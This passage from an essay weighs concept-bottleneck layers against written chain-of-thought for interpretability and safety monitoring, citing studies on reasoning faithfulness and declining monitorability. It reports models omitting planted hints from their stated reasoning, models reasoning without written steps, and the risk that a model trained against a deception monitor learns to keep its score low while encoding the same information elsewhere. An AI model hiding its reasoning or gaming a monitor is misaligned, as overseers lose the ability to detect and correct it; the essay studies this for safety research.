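Helff and colleagues present the steady 95 per cent as evidence that a model can reason in its own activations. But they gave the logic program each puzzle's rules, so the program did the deduction. It makes no more mistakes over five steps than over one. The language model only had to supply the concepts and write the answer. A fairer comparison would give the same program concepts extracted from the puzzle's text by a simpler method.

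Another of their tests shows more clearly what the activations contribute. The model had to match the colours of a train's carriages to a national flag, with descriptions such as "coloured like a tomato" in place of "red". The method raised Gemma's accuracy from 25.7 to 86.0 per cent, compared with 69.0 for GPT-4o, so the autoencoder's features could identify colours that the text never named. The method is also limited by what the autoencoder can detect. In a test of recognising unsafe text, where the rules simply classed anything in a harmful category as unsafe, the method reached 92 per cent on sexual content but only 62 per cent on misinformation, for which the autoencoder had no suitable feature.

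No language model yet seems to derive one concept from another by a stated rule in its own computation. Shani thinks current architectures have not achieved this kind of compositionality, and she doubts that named units alone would produce it. Her position is therefore better supported as a research programme than as advice for building today's models.

### Written reasoning as an alternative

Language models already reason in words when they use chain-of-thought, which means writing out intermediate steps before answering. This practice needs no concept list or labels, and it can combine ideas freely, so "overpriced lobster" takes two words rather than a unit of its own. The steps can also affect the answer, because the model reads its own text as it continues. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a transformer has to write some of its work out as tokens if a task needs more operations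 in sequence than its layers allow.

Whether large models should be made to reason through concepts depends on the architecture. If a model passes unreadable vectors instead of tokens from one step to the next, its opaque serial depth can grow with the length of the text. By that measure, a memory of undecoded sentence vectors like Thought Gestalt's would make a model harder to follow, even though each vector stands for a sentence.

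Written steps may also describe the model's computation poorly. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out four requirements for trusting them. The individual steps must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on them, they must mention every important cause, and the reasoning must be sound. In tests that the paper reviews, researchers planted a suggested answer in the question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. Both models are now old, and the paper notes a criticism that such tests overstate the problem.

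Two studies from September 2026 examined the internals of small models. In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared the strategy a model described with the one that linear probes detected in its hidden states. Across three models and three tasks, agreement ranged from 0.448 to 0.759, where 1 is perfect. The lowest scores came from two-step questions, such as "Who is the mother of Hailey Bieber's spouse?" In 54 per cent of cases, Gemma wrote down an intermediate name that the probe didn't find. Llama scored 0.467 on these questions, slightly below the score of about 0.49 expected from two unrelated sets of labels in the same proportions. The probes were 83 to 91 per cent accurate, so some of the mismatches are probably their errors.

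The researchers then rewarded models for agreement between the two, which improved the scores by about a quarter on average. On multiplication, the models changed how they calculated to match the steps they wrote, but on the other tasks they mostly changed what they reported. Training can therefore make written reasoning more accurate without a concept layer, although this training relied on concepts that researchers had found inside the model.

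Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, had five models answer questions both directly and after written reasoning, and compared the sparse-autoencoder features active at the answer. Removing the features shared by the two ways of answering made the model's direct answer much less likely, while removing random features had almost no effect. The two ways of answering therefore have important concepts in common. But the degree of overlap barely predicted how much removing the shared features affected the direct answer, and some of the important concepts never appeared in the written steps.

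### When models stop writing the steps down

A newer problem is that models need to write out less of their reasoning. After testing frontier models, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The previous best among the models tested was problems of about 6 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

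Other estimates suggest a sudden jump. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that GPT-5.5 could solve half of the tasks that take a person about 3 minutes, and that this task length was doubling every 373 days. At that rate, reaching 30 minutes would take more than three years. But *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* found that Astra had probably already reached 15 to 40 minutes. That estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the tasks in the set.

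The trend toward reasoning without written steps may be hard to avoid. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining and some changes in architecture make models better at reasoning this way. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI has said that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models and that this wasn't intentional.

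Even so, written reasoning remains useful when models produce it. The OpenAI study *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning didn't make monitoring much harder. It also found that a smaller model that reasons at length could be about as capable as a larger one that reasons briefly, and easier to monitor, but would need more computation.

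These findings strengthen the case for looking inside models, but not for putting a concept layer just before the output. If a model solves a 40-minute problem without writing anything, it does the work in its earlier layers. A concept layer at the end would receive only the result and any remaining traces of the steps.

### Which uses justify a concept layer

The case for making a model reason through concepts is strongest for a narrow classifier whose decisions someone has to check. Yang gives healthcare and finance as fields where people need to understand and verify what a model has done. In a task with a few dozen concepts and a few possible answers, experts can check the labels, and a strict bottleneck often reduces accuracy only slightly. Developers could also have a language model score the concepts, then use a human-written rule to turn the scores into a decision. A reviewer could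 then dispute either a score or the rule. The scores could still leak, though yes-or-no values would leak less.

Such a classifier would be a better basis for an explanation than written reasoning alone. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers about chain-of-thought, and found that 14 of the 35 on medicine based their main claims on treating it as an account of the model's computation. The sample is small and GPT-4o may have misclassified some papers, but many of the medical systems might be making decisions that a short list of concepts could support.

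The benefit is less clear for a general model that users want to steer. A user can often just ask for a politer or shorter answer, and researchers can steer ordinary models with concept vectors, much as Steerling-8B's makers steer theirs. Steerling-8B's advantage is its searchable catalogue of concept names. To find out whether built-in concepts also give better control, researchers would need to train matched models with and without them, then compare prompts, post-hoc vectors and built-in concepts on the same requests.

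Safety monitoring is the hardest use for a fixed list of concepts. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring as a way to detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved. The designers will not have thought to list some of these, and a model could represent them in its unnamed concepts. Training against the monitor adds another risk, because a model penalised whenever its "deception" score is high may learn to keep the score low and encode the same information elsewhere. Hong and colleagues used probes as a reward, which carries the same risk, although other interpretability tools also detected their improvements.

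A concept layer could still give monitors evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes. But it would reveal unwritten reasoning only if it were in the middle layers and the reasoning couldn't bypass it. Nobody has yet built a large language model that way.
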